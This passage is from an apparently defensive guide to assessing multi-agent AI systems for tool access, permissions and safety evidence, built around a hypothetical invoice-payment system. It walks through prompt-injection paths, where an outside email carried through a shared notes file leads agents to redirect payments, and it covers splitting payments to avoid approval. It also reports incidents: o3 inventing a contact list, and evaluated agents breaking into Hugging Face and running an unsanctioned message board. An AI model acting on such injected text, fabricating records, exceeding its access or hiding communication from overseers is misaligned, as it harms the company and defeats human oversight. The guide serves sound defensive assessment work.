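# Assessing multi-agent AI systems: tool access, permissions and the evidence required for safety

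## What a multi-agent system consists of and what an assessor must establish

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that can affect one another's actions. Companies already use single agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, and an agent with the right access can also change a record or pay a bill. When several agents work on one job, the output of one becomes the input of another. An assessor, who may work for the company that runs the agents or for an outside auditor, must judge whether the whole system is safe enough to switch on. The assessment starts with a description of the system's parts, what each part can do, and how one part can influence another.

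### Agents and their tools

An agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes text as input and produces text as output. The model can do nothing else on its own, so the software around it, usually called the harness, turns its text into actions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on the task, acts through its tools, and observes the result before starting again. A tool is a function that the agent can call to read or change something outside itself.

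Suppose an agent has to find out whether an invoice has arrived. The model produces a line of text that names the mailbox function and some search terms. The harness runs the function and adds the emails it finds to the model's next input. The model then produces another step, perhaps to open an attachment, and the process repeats until its output marks the task as finished. Reid and colleagues use "plan" loosely, for output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, and they make no claim about understanding.

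The loop separates an agent from ordinary automation that contains a language model. A script that sends each invoice to a model once, copies out the total and stops is not an agent, because a programmer fixed its steps in advance. An agent's next step depends on the model's output, so an assessor cannot determine the sequence of actions by reading the code. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that two paths to the same goal may use different data and different outside services, and that permission for one path does not necessarily cover the other.

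An assessor learns little from the model's name alone. The same model can run in a harness that pauses for human approval before every action or in one that never pauses, and its tools may let it read a database or erase it. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, divide the agent more finely, into model, memory, reasoning patterns, tools and guardrails. Memory is worth listing separately because, if an agent stores records between sessions, an attacker can plant a false one today that affects its actions next month.

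### What joins several agents into one system

Two agents form a system when one can affect what the other does or knows. Any channel that allows this is a link.

The most visible links between agents are messages, either free text or data in a fixed format. Delegation is a stronger kind of link, in which one agent passes a task to another and may pass permissions with it. Some agents can also start new agents. Coding tools do this to work on several parts of a problem at once. Each running copy counts as a separate agent with its own working context, even if all the copies share one specification, so an assessor's count from before launch may be wrong once the system is running. Stopping the parent agent stops the agents it started only if the software passes the signal on.

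People overlook shared stores as links between agents because agents can pass information through them without sending each other anything. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name in the shared file system. Every agent that later came across the file treated its existence as proof that the list was real. The search lasted four days and took more than eight hours of each agent's time, even though humans repeatedly told the agents that there was no list.

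*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) defines a connection from agent U to agent V whenever U may write to a resource that V may read. If V cannot write anything that U reads, nothing flows back. Parisel treats direct communication between agents as two-way even when tasks travel in only one direction, because the returned results can influence the sender. This conservative rule identifies where influence is possible but gives no evidence that any has occurred.

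### An invoice-payment system as the running example

The following small system is hypothetical. One company runs four agents that process supplier invoices, and the number of agents stays at four.

| Agent | Tools that reach outside the system | Exchanges messages with | Shared notes file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Reads the supplier mailbox; fetches web pages | Coordinator | Reads and writes |
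| Records agent | Reads the supplier register; edits the register, including bank details | Coordinator | Reads and writes |
| Payment agent | Submits payments | Coordinator | Reads and writes |
| Coordinator | None | Intake, records and payment agents | Reads and writes |

Only payments above $5,000 need a clerk's approval. This approval is the only human step, and it counts as a component of the system, as do the agents, the tools and the notes file.

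Four agents make six possible pairs, and the notes file connects all six. Every agent can read the file and write to it, so by Parisel's rule it creates 4 × 3 = 12 directed connections. Through the file, the intake agent, which reads outside email, can pass text to the payment agent, which spends money, without involving the coordinator. A diagram of the message traffic would not show this route. Messages connect only three pairs, each including the coordinator, so the diagram would suggest that the coordinator stands between the intake and payment agents.

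### Tools, permissions and authority

The question of what an agent "can do" covers four different things, and an assessor needs to distinguish them.

A tool is a function that an agent can try to call. A list of the payment agent's tools would show that it can try to submit payments, but whether a call succeeds depends on its granted permissions, meaning what its own credentials and settings allow. Here they allow a payment of $3,000 but hold one of $8,000 until the clerk approves it. If the company raised the limit for payments without approval to $50,000, the agent would be much more dangerous, even with the same tool.

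An agent's effective permissions cover everything it can cause to happen, including through other components. The intake agent has no tool for editing the supplier register. But if it writes in the notes file that a supplier has changed banks, and the records agent reads the note and updates the register, the intake agent has in effect changed the bank details. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes why this is hard to control when a person starts a task that passes through several agents. Letting each agent inherit the person's full authority gives it far more than it needs, but the task may never get finished if each agent works only under its own identity.

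Intended authority is what the responsible person or organisation meant the agent to do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a retrieval agent that receives a "summarize" subtask and should not also receive write access. Its credentials may well include that access if whoever set it up copied them from a broader role. No error will appear, because the access system is working as configured. Only the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, can settle what the agent was meant to do.

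Zhou and Zhang distinguish an approval, which is an explicit confirmation for a sensitive operation, from the standing grant under which an agent does its routine work. They add that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next. For instance, the records agent may be allowed to read a supplier's bank details but not to send them to someone outside the company.

### Three tiers of governance

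How much of a system an assessor can inspect depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, sets their objectives and permissions, and controls the medium through which they interact. If that organisation cooperates, an assessor can read each agent's instructions and credentials, follow a task through the logs, and run the assembled system in a sandbox before launch. Where an outside vendor supplies the model or runs the agent, Reid and colleagues count the organisation and the vendor as joint deployers of one agent, so the system remains under singular governance. But the assessor will probably have to rely on the vendor's account of how the model behaves.

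Federated governance covers several organisations whose agents interact under an agreed framework, such as a contract or the terms of a marketplace. For example, a procurement agent might negotiate with a supplier's agent under a standing agreement. Walmart already uses agents from the firm Pactum to negotiate with suppliers, though the suppliers' side is still human. An assessor working for one participant can examine that participant's agents fully, but cannot see the design, configuration or running state of a counterparty agent, meaning one that another organisation operates. Each organisation's logs also stop at its own boundary unless the framework provides for combining them. The framework can also require joint testing. Without it, the assessor has to build stand-ins for the missing agents, and the reliability of the results depends on how accurate the assumptions behind those stand-ins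 are. An "organisation" can be a division or even a team, so a single large company may contain a federated system.

Open environments have no common authority. The assessor may not know who operates a counterparty, what it is trying to achieve, or whether it is an AI agent. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems at first. The assessor can then inspect only the organisation's own agents, and can test only how well they withstand an attacker. The test results also become outdated as other people's agents and services change.

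Wibowo and Polyzos divide systems into two kinds: closed systems under unified control and open ones that connect agents from different developers. A middle tier, for systems whose parties are bound by contract, is useful to an assessor because a contract can create a right to see logs or demand a test that would not otherwise exist.

The invoice system may not be a case of singular governance, although it looks like one. Reid and colleagues caution that a system built to deal with a human supplier grows as soon as the supplier starts using an agent for the exchange. The company cannot reliably tell whether a person or an agent wrote an email, or a web page that the intake agent fetches, so it cannot determine the system's tier from its own configuration files alone. Unless supplier contracts specify otherwise, it is safer to assume that the intake agent works in an open environment and the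 other three agents sit behind it.

### How common connected agents are

Systems of this type were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues report that deliberate coordination between agents was "rare". They found that organisations had several agents but were not building systems that explicitly connected them, and they had not yet seen a firm intentionally link agents across business functions through explicit protocols. The exceptions they found included coding products that start worker agents in parallel, and office assistants that serve different employees and can interact through a shared document or calendar. In some customer-service systems, a routing agent passes a query to a specialist agent, but usually in a single hand-off with only one agent active at a time.

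This finding is an informed impression based on consultations with selected firms, including online marketplaces, insurers, financial companies and start-ups that sell agents. The acknowledgements list ten people who helped with these consultations. They were not a survey, and the report gives no rate of adoption. Products that link agents do exist, and the same report lists an orchestrator from the software company ServiceNow that coordinates specialised agents across departments. A year earlier, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) had described the business case for such links in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. For example, an agent that handles new hires has to coordinate with the agents that set up computer access and payroll. The business case is clear, but the consultations found little sign that firms had acted on it. The invoice system, which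 links correspondence, record-keeping and payment, therefore seems somewhat more advanced than what most of those firms were running.

### The questions an assessor has to answer

The assessor has to establish what each part can do. The table above gives the company's description of its system, but the live credentials may differ from it. An old test account with wider access would not appear in any diagram.

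The assessor must separately establish how the parts can interact, including whether text from a supplier's email can reach the notes file unchanged and whether the records agent will edit bank details based on a note alone. If amounts can be split, large sums can also avoid the clerk's check. Twenty payments of $4,900 total $98,000, and none of them needs approval.

A safety claim such as "The system will not pay a fraudulent account" is about all four agents working together, so separate tests of each agent cannot establish it. As Reid and colleagues put it in 2025, a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection. A developer can set out the argument as a safety case, which states the claim, the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it, and concludes that the system is safe enough for a given use. The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the failure must be and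 how much harm it would do.

Some of that evidence will usually be missing, and the assessor has to decide what to do about it. Conventional risk assessment requires a full list of a system's activities before approval, but nobody can write one for an agent with a broad remit. Reid and colleagues report that many systems never get past the experimental stage for this reason, and that companies usually get the others approved by restricting what the agents may do. For the invoice system, that might mean lowering the $5,000 threshold or leaving changes of bank details to a person.

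## Finding out which tools each component has

A company's description of its agents may be wrong or out of date, so an assessor has to check it against the running system. For each agent, the assessor collects lists of tools from five places and looks for tools that are missing from some of them.

### Collecting the five lists

The assessor should start with the design documents, including diagrams, specifications and approval papers that record what the agent was supposed to need. The assessor should note individual functions, such as "edit bank details", because one product can contain dozens.

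The deployed configuration shows what the company set up. Reid and colleagues use "scaffold" for the software that gives a model access to particular tools and services. The assessor should copy the scaffold's settings from the machine that runs the agent, since the version in the company's code repository may be older.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools and sends a list of them on request, so one line of configuration can give an agent many tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that GitHub's official server offers more than 90, some of which delete files. The assessor can request the list with the agent's own credentials and save the reply. The full list matters because, as *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) explains,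 once a company admits a server, the software on the agent's side typically makes every listed tool available to the model.

The fourth list covers the services that the agent's credentials can reach, whether or not it has a tool for them. For each account and access token the agent holds, the assessor asks the service's administrator what that credential permits. Shared accounts need particular attention. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, warns in *What is a Baseline?* that a simple data-processing agent can inherit powerful system controls from a shared account.

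Execution logs show which tools the agent has called. The assessor needs logs from both the agent's own software and the services that received the calls, because a call that bypasses the software will appear only in the service's logs. Each log also covers a limited period, so a log from March will not contain year-end work. To test whether a company's records are adequate, Infosecurity Magazine suggests picking one consequential action from last week and trying to establish, from existing records alone, which agent took it and what that agent had permission to do at the time.

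### What the mismatches mean

Suppose the assessor collects these lists for the invoice system. The results below are hypothetical and leave out most of the tools on which all five lists agree.

| Agent and function | Design documents | Configuration | Server's list | Credentials | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent: edit the register | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payment agent: check the name on a bank account | Yes | No | No | No | No |
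| Intake agent: send email | No | Mail server named, no limit on functions | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records agent: delete a supplier | No | No | No | Yes, through an old test account | No |
| All four agents: read and write the notes file | Described, but missing from the diagram | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An early specification called for the account-name check, but nobody built it. Such mismatches are often harmless leftovers from an old plan, but this one concerns a safeguard. Anyone relying on the specification would believe that the payment agent verifies accounts, and could count the missing check as a control in a safety case.

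The intake agent has an undeclared ability to send email. The company connected it to a mail server so that it could read the supplier mailbox, but never restricted which of the server's functions it could use. The agent can therefore reply to a fraudulent supplier from the company's own address, which nobody considered when approving the system.

The agent can delete a supplier, but its logs contain no deletions. The logs cover only the tasks and inputs it has met so far, so they do not show what it would do with an unusual email, or with a new tool that could use the old account. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes how such access builds up when permissions are added for new features and not removed when those features are withdrawn.

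A tool that appears only in the logs would be more urgent than any of these. The company might have since removed the tool, another agent might be using the same account, or the agent might have found a route to it that nobody knew about. Until the assessor knows which explanation is right, they cannot trust the other four lists to be complete.

Suppose the company closes the test account, limits the intake agent to reading mail, and marks the account-name check as not built. The tools then match the company's description again, but the notes file still needs attention.

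### Shared stores as channels

The company's diagram shows three two-way message routes, or six one-way links. The inventory also shows that all four agents have a tool for reading the notes file and a tool for writing to it.

Parisel's rule turns such entries into links. If W agents can write to a store, R can read it and B can do both, the store creates W × R − B directed links. For the notes file, this gives the 12 already counted, six more than the diagram shows. If the payment agent could no longer read the file, the file would create 4 × 3 − 3 = 9 links, none of them to the payment agent.

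The inventory therefore has to include shared files, databases, calendars and task queues, even if the company regards them as storage. It also has to cover channels that nobody planned. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has since said that it intends its agents to remain isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation. An assessor who relied on the intended design would have counted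 no links between those agents.

### Why the list goes out of date

Even an accurate inventory describes the system only on the day the assessor made it. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* reports that almost all programs that connect agents to MCP servers enable new tools automatically while they are running. If the operator of a remote server adds a function for deleting a code repository, agents that use these programs gain it without anyone's approval and without any change to the company's configuration file.

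A tool can also change while its name, description and version number stay the same. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded how 59 tools on 16 published servers responded to a fixed set of inputs, repeated eleven times over eleven weeks, ignoring details such as timestamps that vary naturally. Seven tools gave different responses although the researchers had fixed their versions, and three of the seven changed after a reinstallation of the same versions. One likely reason is that tools depend on other software and remote services that the fixed version number does not cover. The sample is small, and a changed response is not necessarily a harmful one.

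Such changes can be hard to notice from an agent's results. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced tools with altered versions, which contaminated 15 of an agent's 16 tasks. Checking the tools against their recorded responses reduced the number to 9, but the agent's measured success rate was the same with and without the check, so a company that tracked only task completion would have missed the problem.

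Some agents can start sub-agents, which may have tools that the parent lacks. The inventory therefore needs an entry for every type of sub-agent that an agent can start, listing its tools and whether it can start others. The logs should also identify the sub-agent that made each call. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, argue that people who approve actions cannot easily see the whole chain, because each agent's screen shows only its own tools. They drew up their list of threats with the help of generative AI and had an expert review it, so this weakness is plausible but unmeasured.

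Some tools are so general that their names reveal little about what an agent can do with them. A shell runs any command the agent types, and a browser can operate almost any website. GovTech's distinction between tools and the capabilities they enable is most useful here, because a shell is one tool that can copy files, install programs and send data over a network. An assessor cannot list everything a shell can do, so the inventory should record its limits, such as the account it runs under, the folders it can open and the network addresses it can contact. If there are no such limits, the assessor should record that.

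Skills cause a similar problem. These are bundles of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when a task requires them. According to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), the field where a skill's author can list permissions does not restrict the skill, so the skill may have access to far more than the author lists. Browsers and phones, by contrast, block extensions and apps from access that their developers did not request.

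### What studies of public tool servers have found

Anyone can publish an MCP server, and several research groups have examined public servers. Their results give some idea of how often tool descriptions are wrong and how often they change.

In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and used a language model to compare each description with the underlying code. They found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 9.93%, and 35% of the servers had at least one. Another 11.3% of the tools had no description. According to its description, one tool would ask for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order immediately. Another was described as converting PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service.

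The 9.93% figure overstates how many tools can do things their descriptions omit. The most common fault, at 35.4% of the mismatches, was a description that exaggerated what the code could do. Undeclared side effects, such as changing files or sending data elsewhere, were the main fault in 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 2.5% of all the tools. On 400 real tools that the researchers had labelled by hand, 96% of the mismatches flagged by the automated checker were correct, and it found 97% of all the mismatches.

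Two studies report different rates of change among MCP servers, mostly because they counted different things. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or network address. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed 19,099 servers over 89 days and found that three-quarters of those with enough observations never changed. The servers that changed in Kraishan's data make up 21% of the whole registry, which is close to the one-quarter that changed in Bharti's.

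Kraishan classed 40.6% of the multi-version servers as having changed silently, meaning their description or destination changed while their identifiers stayed the same. Many of these changes were only reworded descriptions. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) moved their network address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but a company that had already installed the server would receive no notice and could not tell a migration from a takeover. The scan found no openly malicious instructions in the tool descriptions of 14,353 servers, but it could not have detected disguised ones.

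The registry does not store tool definitions, so neither registry study could show how tools changed between versions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, therefore installed 515 servers and compared 9,273 of their past versions. By the latest versions, developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in the earliest versions and removed 22.1%. The average number of tools per server also grew. Tools changed much faster than the registry entries suggest, and these changes took less than two years, since MCP dates only from late 2024.

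Public servers also stop working. In a separate set of remotely hosted servers, Liu and colleagues found that the share that responded fell from 72.7% to 52.0% over twelve weeks. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that, of 400 randomly chosen servers of the kind that users install on their own machines, only 48.8% completed the opening exchange with the test program and 37.5% never started. If a server does not respond during an inventory, the assessor should record its tools as unknown, because it may be working again the next day.

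These rates don't apply directly to a company's own system, because many registry entries are hobby projects or abandoned code, and a company would presumably choose its payment software more carefully. But the studies show that a published description is weak evidence of what a tool does, and that a check made at installation may soon be out of date.

### What to record and when to repeat the inventory

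For each tool, the inventory should record the version, the person responsible for it, whether it reads or writes, whether its effects can be undone, and what data it can access. Three entries for the invoice system might look like this.

| | Fetch web pages | Edit supplier register | Submit payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Owner | Purchasing manager | Finance systems manager | Head of accounts payable |
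| Reads or writes | Reads, but a request can carry text out | Writes | Writes |
| Reversible | Not if data has left the company | Yes, if the register keeps old values | Rarely, once the bank has sent the money |
| Data reached | Any public web page | Bank details of every supplier | The company's bank account |

The assessor has to consider these answers in context. An edit to the register is reversible on its own, but a payment made to the wrong account before the edit is reversed may not be. MCP lets a server's author attach optional safety annotations, which could supply some of the answers, but 58.8% of the tools in the random draw lacked them. Chen and colleagues note that such annotations are untrusted under the MCP specification, so the assessor should check any that exist.

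A new inventory, at least for the affected agents, is needed when:

- someone changes an agent's configuration, credentials or the types of sub-agent it can start;
- a server's tool list, version or network address changes;
- agents gain access to a new shared store;
- the logs show a call to a tool that is not in the inventory.

Software can detect changes to a tool list by storing a hash of it. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if any character does. Bharti recommends rechecking a registry description whenever its hash changes and also checking the full catalogue regularly. In Bharti's simulation, rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions later changed. A company with a dozen servers can compare all of its hashes every day.

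A hash of a tool's description will not reveal a change in the tool's behaviour. To detect one, the assessor can save the tool's responses to a set of test inputs and run the same inputs again later, as Chen and colleagues did. This method misses behaviour that the inputs do not trigger and effects that do not appear in the response, such as a copy of the data sent elsewhere. It also mainly suits tools that only read data. Repeating a test input on the live payment tool would send real money, so the company needs a test version, and the assessor must confirm that it matches the live one.

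## Working out what each component is effectively permitted to do

Once the inventory is complete, the assessor has to find out which permissions each tool has and which components would act on each agent's requests. A short calculation then gives an upper limit on each agent's effective permissions. For a system the size of the invoice example, this calculation fits on one page.

### Where an agent's grants come from

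An agent's permissions usually come with a credential, and any program that presents the credential gets them. For example, if the records agent logs in to the supplier register with a service account, which is a login for software instead of a person, it has every right that an administrator has ever given that account.

An access token is a string of characters that a service issues and later accepts as proof of permission. Many web services issue tokens under the OAuth standard. A token has scopes, which define what its holder may do, and usually an expiry time. Scopes often permit more than the job requires. For example, the intake agent needs to read one folder of supplier invoices, but the mail service may offer only a scope for reading the whole mailbox.

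Some agents use a human user's credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that services often cannot tell such an agent from the user. The agent can do whatever the user can, and the logs attribute its actions to the user. Agents that operate a web browser are even harder to limit, because they click through pages like a person and so bypass the controls that services apply to tokens.

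Programs also get rights from the operating system, normally all the rights of the account that started them. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* illustrates the problem with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the copying program two file names, so the program needs the right to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which could do its job with no other access. An agent that runs shell commands is usually in the same position as `cp`, because it produces file names as text and needs the right to open whatever it names.

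Shared credentials make this harder to see. Suppose the records agent and the payment agent both log in as "finance-service". The register's log will show that finance-service changed a bank account, but not which agent did it. Each agent also has the other's rights, even though their tool lists still look separate. The assessor should therefore start by listing each credential with every component that can use it, and treat each of those components as having all of the credential's rights.

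South's remedy is for an agent to prove both which agent it is and whom it is acting for, so that a log entry might read "payment agent, for the head of accounts payable". This works less well for an agent that serves a group. If a junior clerk and the head of accounts payable both give the coordinator instructions in one chat channel, someone has to decide whose permissions apply, and South found no popular protocol that supports such shared agents. Until the company can show otherwise, the assessor should assume that the agent gives both people the wider permissions.

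### Delegation, re-authorisation and revocation

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists three ways for a user to give an agent authority. In direct delegation, the agent receives specific permissions that the user holds. In proxy delegation, the agent acts through an intermediary service or token. In temporary delegation, the agent gets access that expires automatically.

Authority should narrow at each step of a delegation. Suppose the accounts payable manager, who may edit any supplier and pay any invoice, asks the coordinator to pay one invoice for $3,200. The records agent needs only to read one supplier's entry, and the payment agent needs only to send $3,200 to one account. If the software forwards the manager's token, both agents receive the manager's full authority.

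South reports that chains of agents lack a clear mechanism for this narrowing. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes tokens for delegated authority, built on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a standard for confirming who a user is. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a standard way to record the chain of delegation so that a service can validate it. Both are proposals, so the assessor has to check whether the product in use does anything similar.

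Re-authorisation means checking permission again at each privileged action, not only when the task begins. Suppose the manager approves a batch of invoices at 9:00, a supplier's bank details change at 11:00, and the payment agent pays that supplier at 11:05. Checking again at 11:05 could catch the change, which a 9:00 check would miss, but only if the check compares the account with the one the manager approved. A check that covers only whether the payment agent may submit payments would pass both times.

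People cannot do all of this checking. South expects users to face thousands of authorisation requests and to start approving them by reflex. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some approval systems let an action go ahead if nobody responds in time. In their example, an attacker submits a request on a Friday with a two-hour limit, and it goes through before anyone looks on Monday. For the invoice system, the assessor should find out what happens to an $8,000 payment if the clerk never answers.

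The company may also need to withdraw a permission while a task is running. A long task can outlast its first token, as South notes, so the software has to obtain new ones. If it obtains them automatically, the expiry time no longer limits the agent's access. An assessor can test revocation by cancelling the coordinator's credential partway through a task and checking whether the payment agent can still use a token that the coordinator passed on earlier.

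Some authority is very hard to take back. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, points out that anyone who holds a blockchain account's private key controls its assets. If the company paid suppliers in cryptocurrency and the payment agent's key leaked, cancelling the agent's login would not protect the money. The company would have to move it to an account with a different key before someone used the leaked key to take it.

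### The confused deputy

An agent that lacks a permission can sometimes get another agent to use that permission on its behalf. In computer security, a program that uses its legitimate authority for the wrong party is called a "confused deputy". The records agent is a confused deputy when it changes bank details because of the intake agent's note. The register's access controls do not block the change, because the request is valid and comes from an authorised account.

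Nguyen and colleagues' list of threats includes a version of this attack in which the deputy has so many tools that it often picks the wrong one. They cite tests in which overloaded agents chose wrongly up to 50% of the time. But those tests involved single agents, and they claim only that the figure applies "directionally" to delegation between agents. Their work therefore leaves open how often one agent can misdirect another.

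Agents built on language models are easy to confuse because instructions and data reach them as the same kind of text. South contrasts this with ordinary software, where clicking a button is a clear instruction. A user may forward an agent a long email thread with a short request on top, and the agent has to work out from the whole thread what the user has authorised.

Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* distinguishes the transfer of rights from the transfer of information. Under its "post" rule, one party writes to a file and another reads it, as with a mailbox, and nobody gains a new right over the file. In conventional software, the main worry is that such a channel might leak secrets. Between language-model agents, the text in the file can also be an instruction, so an assessor should treat shared files, and every other channel that carries information,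 as channels that may also carry requests.

Tool servers can also be deputies. When an agent calls a tool over MCP, the server often has to log in to another service. South notes that MCP has not fully standardised this second login and that companies often write their own code for it. If the server uses one powerful account for everyone, an agent with narrow permissions may be able to do far more through the server than its own credential allows.

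### Calculating effective permissions

To calculate the effective permissions of one agent, the assessor takes these steps:

1. Start a set with the agent's own grants.
2. Add the grants of every component, including people, that would act on a request from the agent or from any component already added. A request can travel through any link, such as a message or a note in a shared file.
3. Add any joint outcome whose required permissions are all in the set.
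4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The procedure always ends because the set only grows and the system has a finite number of permissions. If the assessor does not know whether a component would act on a request, they assume that it would.

For step 3, the assessor has to list the joint outcomes. Two are enough for this example. Paying an account of one's own choosing requires permission both to edit bank details and to submit payments. Disclosing suppliers' bank details requires permission both to read the register and to fetch web pages, since a web address can carry text out of the company.

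Here is the calculation for the intake agent, after the company has limited it to reading mail.

| Round | Added to the set | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Read the mailbox; fetch web pages; message the coordinator; read and write the notes file | The intake agent's own grants |
| 1 | Message the records and payment agents | The coordinator acts on the intake agent's messages |
| 1 | Read the register; edit it, including bank details | The records agent acts on notes in the file |
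| 1 | Submit payments of up to $5,000 | The payment agent acts on notes in the file |
| 1 | Pay an account of one's own choosing; disclose bank details | All the required permissions are now in the set |
| 2 | Make payments above $5,000 | The clerk approves payments that match the register |
| 3 | Nothing | The calculation ends |

The intake agent was given no permission to change the register or spend money, but it can effectively do both. An assessor can also start the calculation with a stranger outside the company who can only send an email. If the intake agent would act on the text of that email, everything in the table follows. The stranger writes that a supplier has changed banks, the intake agent copies this into the notes file, the records agent updates the register, and the payment agent pays the supplier's next genuine invoice into the stranger's account. The company never gave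 any one agent the power to do this, and each agent stays within its own permissions.

The clerk appears in the table because a comparison with the register is useless once someone has altered it. If the clerk instead phoned the supplier on a number from the signed contract, the assessor could reasonably remove the entry for round 2.

The calculation can also check a proposed fix. Stopping the payment agent from reading the notes file would remove three of the twelve links that the file creates, but it would not change the final set. The intake agent could still message the coordinator, and the coordinator could still message the payment agent, so the calculation would reach the same set one round later.

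The set records whether an agent can submit payments, but not how many. The clerk checks only payments above $5,000, so an agent could move $250,000 unchecked in less than an hour by submitting fifty payments of $5,000, if the bank accepted one a minute.

To limit total spending, the company needs a cap that applies to the bank account as a whole. If the cap is $20,000 a day and nobody notices the fraud for five days, the company could lose at most $100,000 through unapproved payments. If the cap applied to each agent separately, ten copies of the payment agent could spend $200,000 a day.

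### Permissions that are safe apart and unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this calculation. It starts with a set A of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule (S, T) means that anything that has all the capabilities in S can also obtain those in T. The calculation sets C₀ = A, then forms each Cᵢ₊₁ by adding to Cᵢ the T of every rule whose S is contained in Cᵢ. The final set is the "closure" of A. The work grows roughly in proportion to the total length of the rules, so a computer can handle far larger systems than the invoice example.

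Spera's central theorem needs only one rule, {u₁, u₂} → {f}, where f is a forbidden outcome. An agent with only u₁ or only u₂ cannot reach f, but the two agents together can. In the invoice system, u₁ is editing bank details, u₂ is submitting payments, and f is paying an account of one's choosing. A diagram with arrows between pairs of capabilities would not show this, because an arrow from u₁ to f means u₁ is enough on its own.

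Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new, and security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. An assessor needs to know whether the assumptions hold in a real system, and several are doubtful.

The assessor has to know all the rules. If the rule about bank details and payments is missing, f never enters the set and the system looks safe. Spera suggests learning rules from records of past activity, but the abstract lists this as both a result and an open problem. Past records would also miss any combination that nobody has tried yet.

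Capabilities also never expire in Spera's framework, whereas a real token does and a real approval may cover only one payment. This makes the calculated set too large, which is acceptable for an upper limit. The lack of quantities in the rules is a bigger problem, because they treat one payment and fifty alike. The rules also cannot express a condition such as "the payment goes through unless the clerk objects". The cautious approach is to assume that the clerk does not object.

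Finally, the theorem pools everything the two agents have, which is right only if each would use its permissions for the other or if a third party can direct both. Two agents with no direct or indirect link do not become dangerous just because the same company owns them.

Spera also examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% of them contained a step that needed several earlier capabilities at once (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%). This suggests that such steps are common in ordinary work, but it is weak evidence of danger because the figure includes harmless combinations. Spera has a commercial interest in the method, which is the subject of a provisional patent.

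### What an upper limit can and cannot tell an assessor

Miller and Shapiro illustrate the gap between granted and effective permissions with a password file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, he can effectively read the file. This depends on how Alice behaves, so a calculation from permissions alone can reliably show only that someone cannot gain access or that they might.

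The table for the intake agent therefore lists actions it may be able to cause, without showing how likely they are. Suppose a tester leaves 200 notes about changed bank details for the records agent. The table would be the same whether the records agent edited the register in response to 150 of them or none. Two hundred refusals would be encouraging, but they would not justify deleting the entry, because a differently worded note might still succeed.

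A finding that one component cannot affect another is reliable only if the list of links is complete. In the OpenAI evaluation where agents set up an unsanctioned message board, this calculation would have wrongly shown that the agents could not affect one another, because nobody had listed the board.

An assessor can tighten the limit by accounting for how some components behave. Miller and Shapiro argue that security research spent thirty years treating every program as hostile and so overlooked programs whose purpose is to restrict access. Suppose a short, conventional program sits between the records agent and the register, and rejects any change of bank details that lacks a code the company has posted to the supplier. An assessor can read this program, confirm that nothing can bypass it, and exclude the power to change bank details from the calculation.

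This is a reason to doubt Spera's claim that better component design cannot fix the problem. A well-designed component can block a dangerous combination if the assessor can rely on how it behaves. An instruction in the records agent's prompt to "verify all changes" is not enough, because nobody can tell from it how the model will handle every possible note.

### When the calculation has a definite answer

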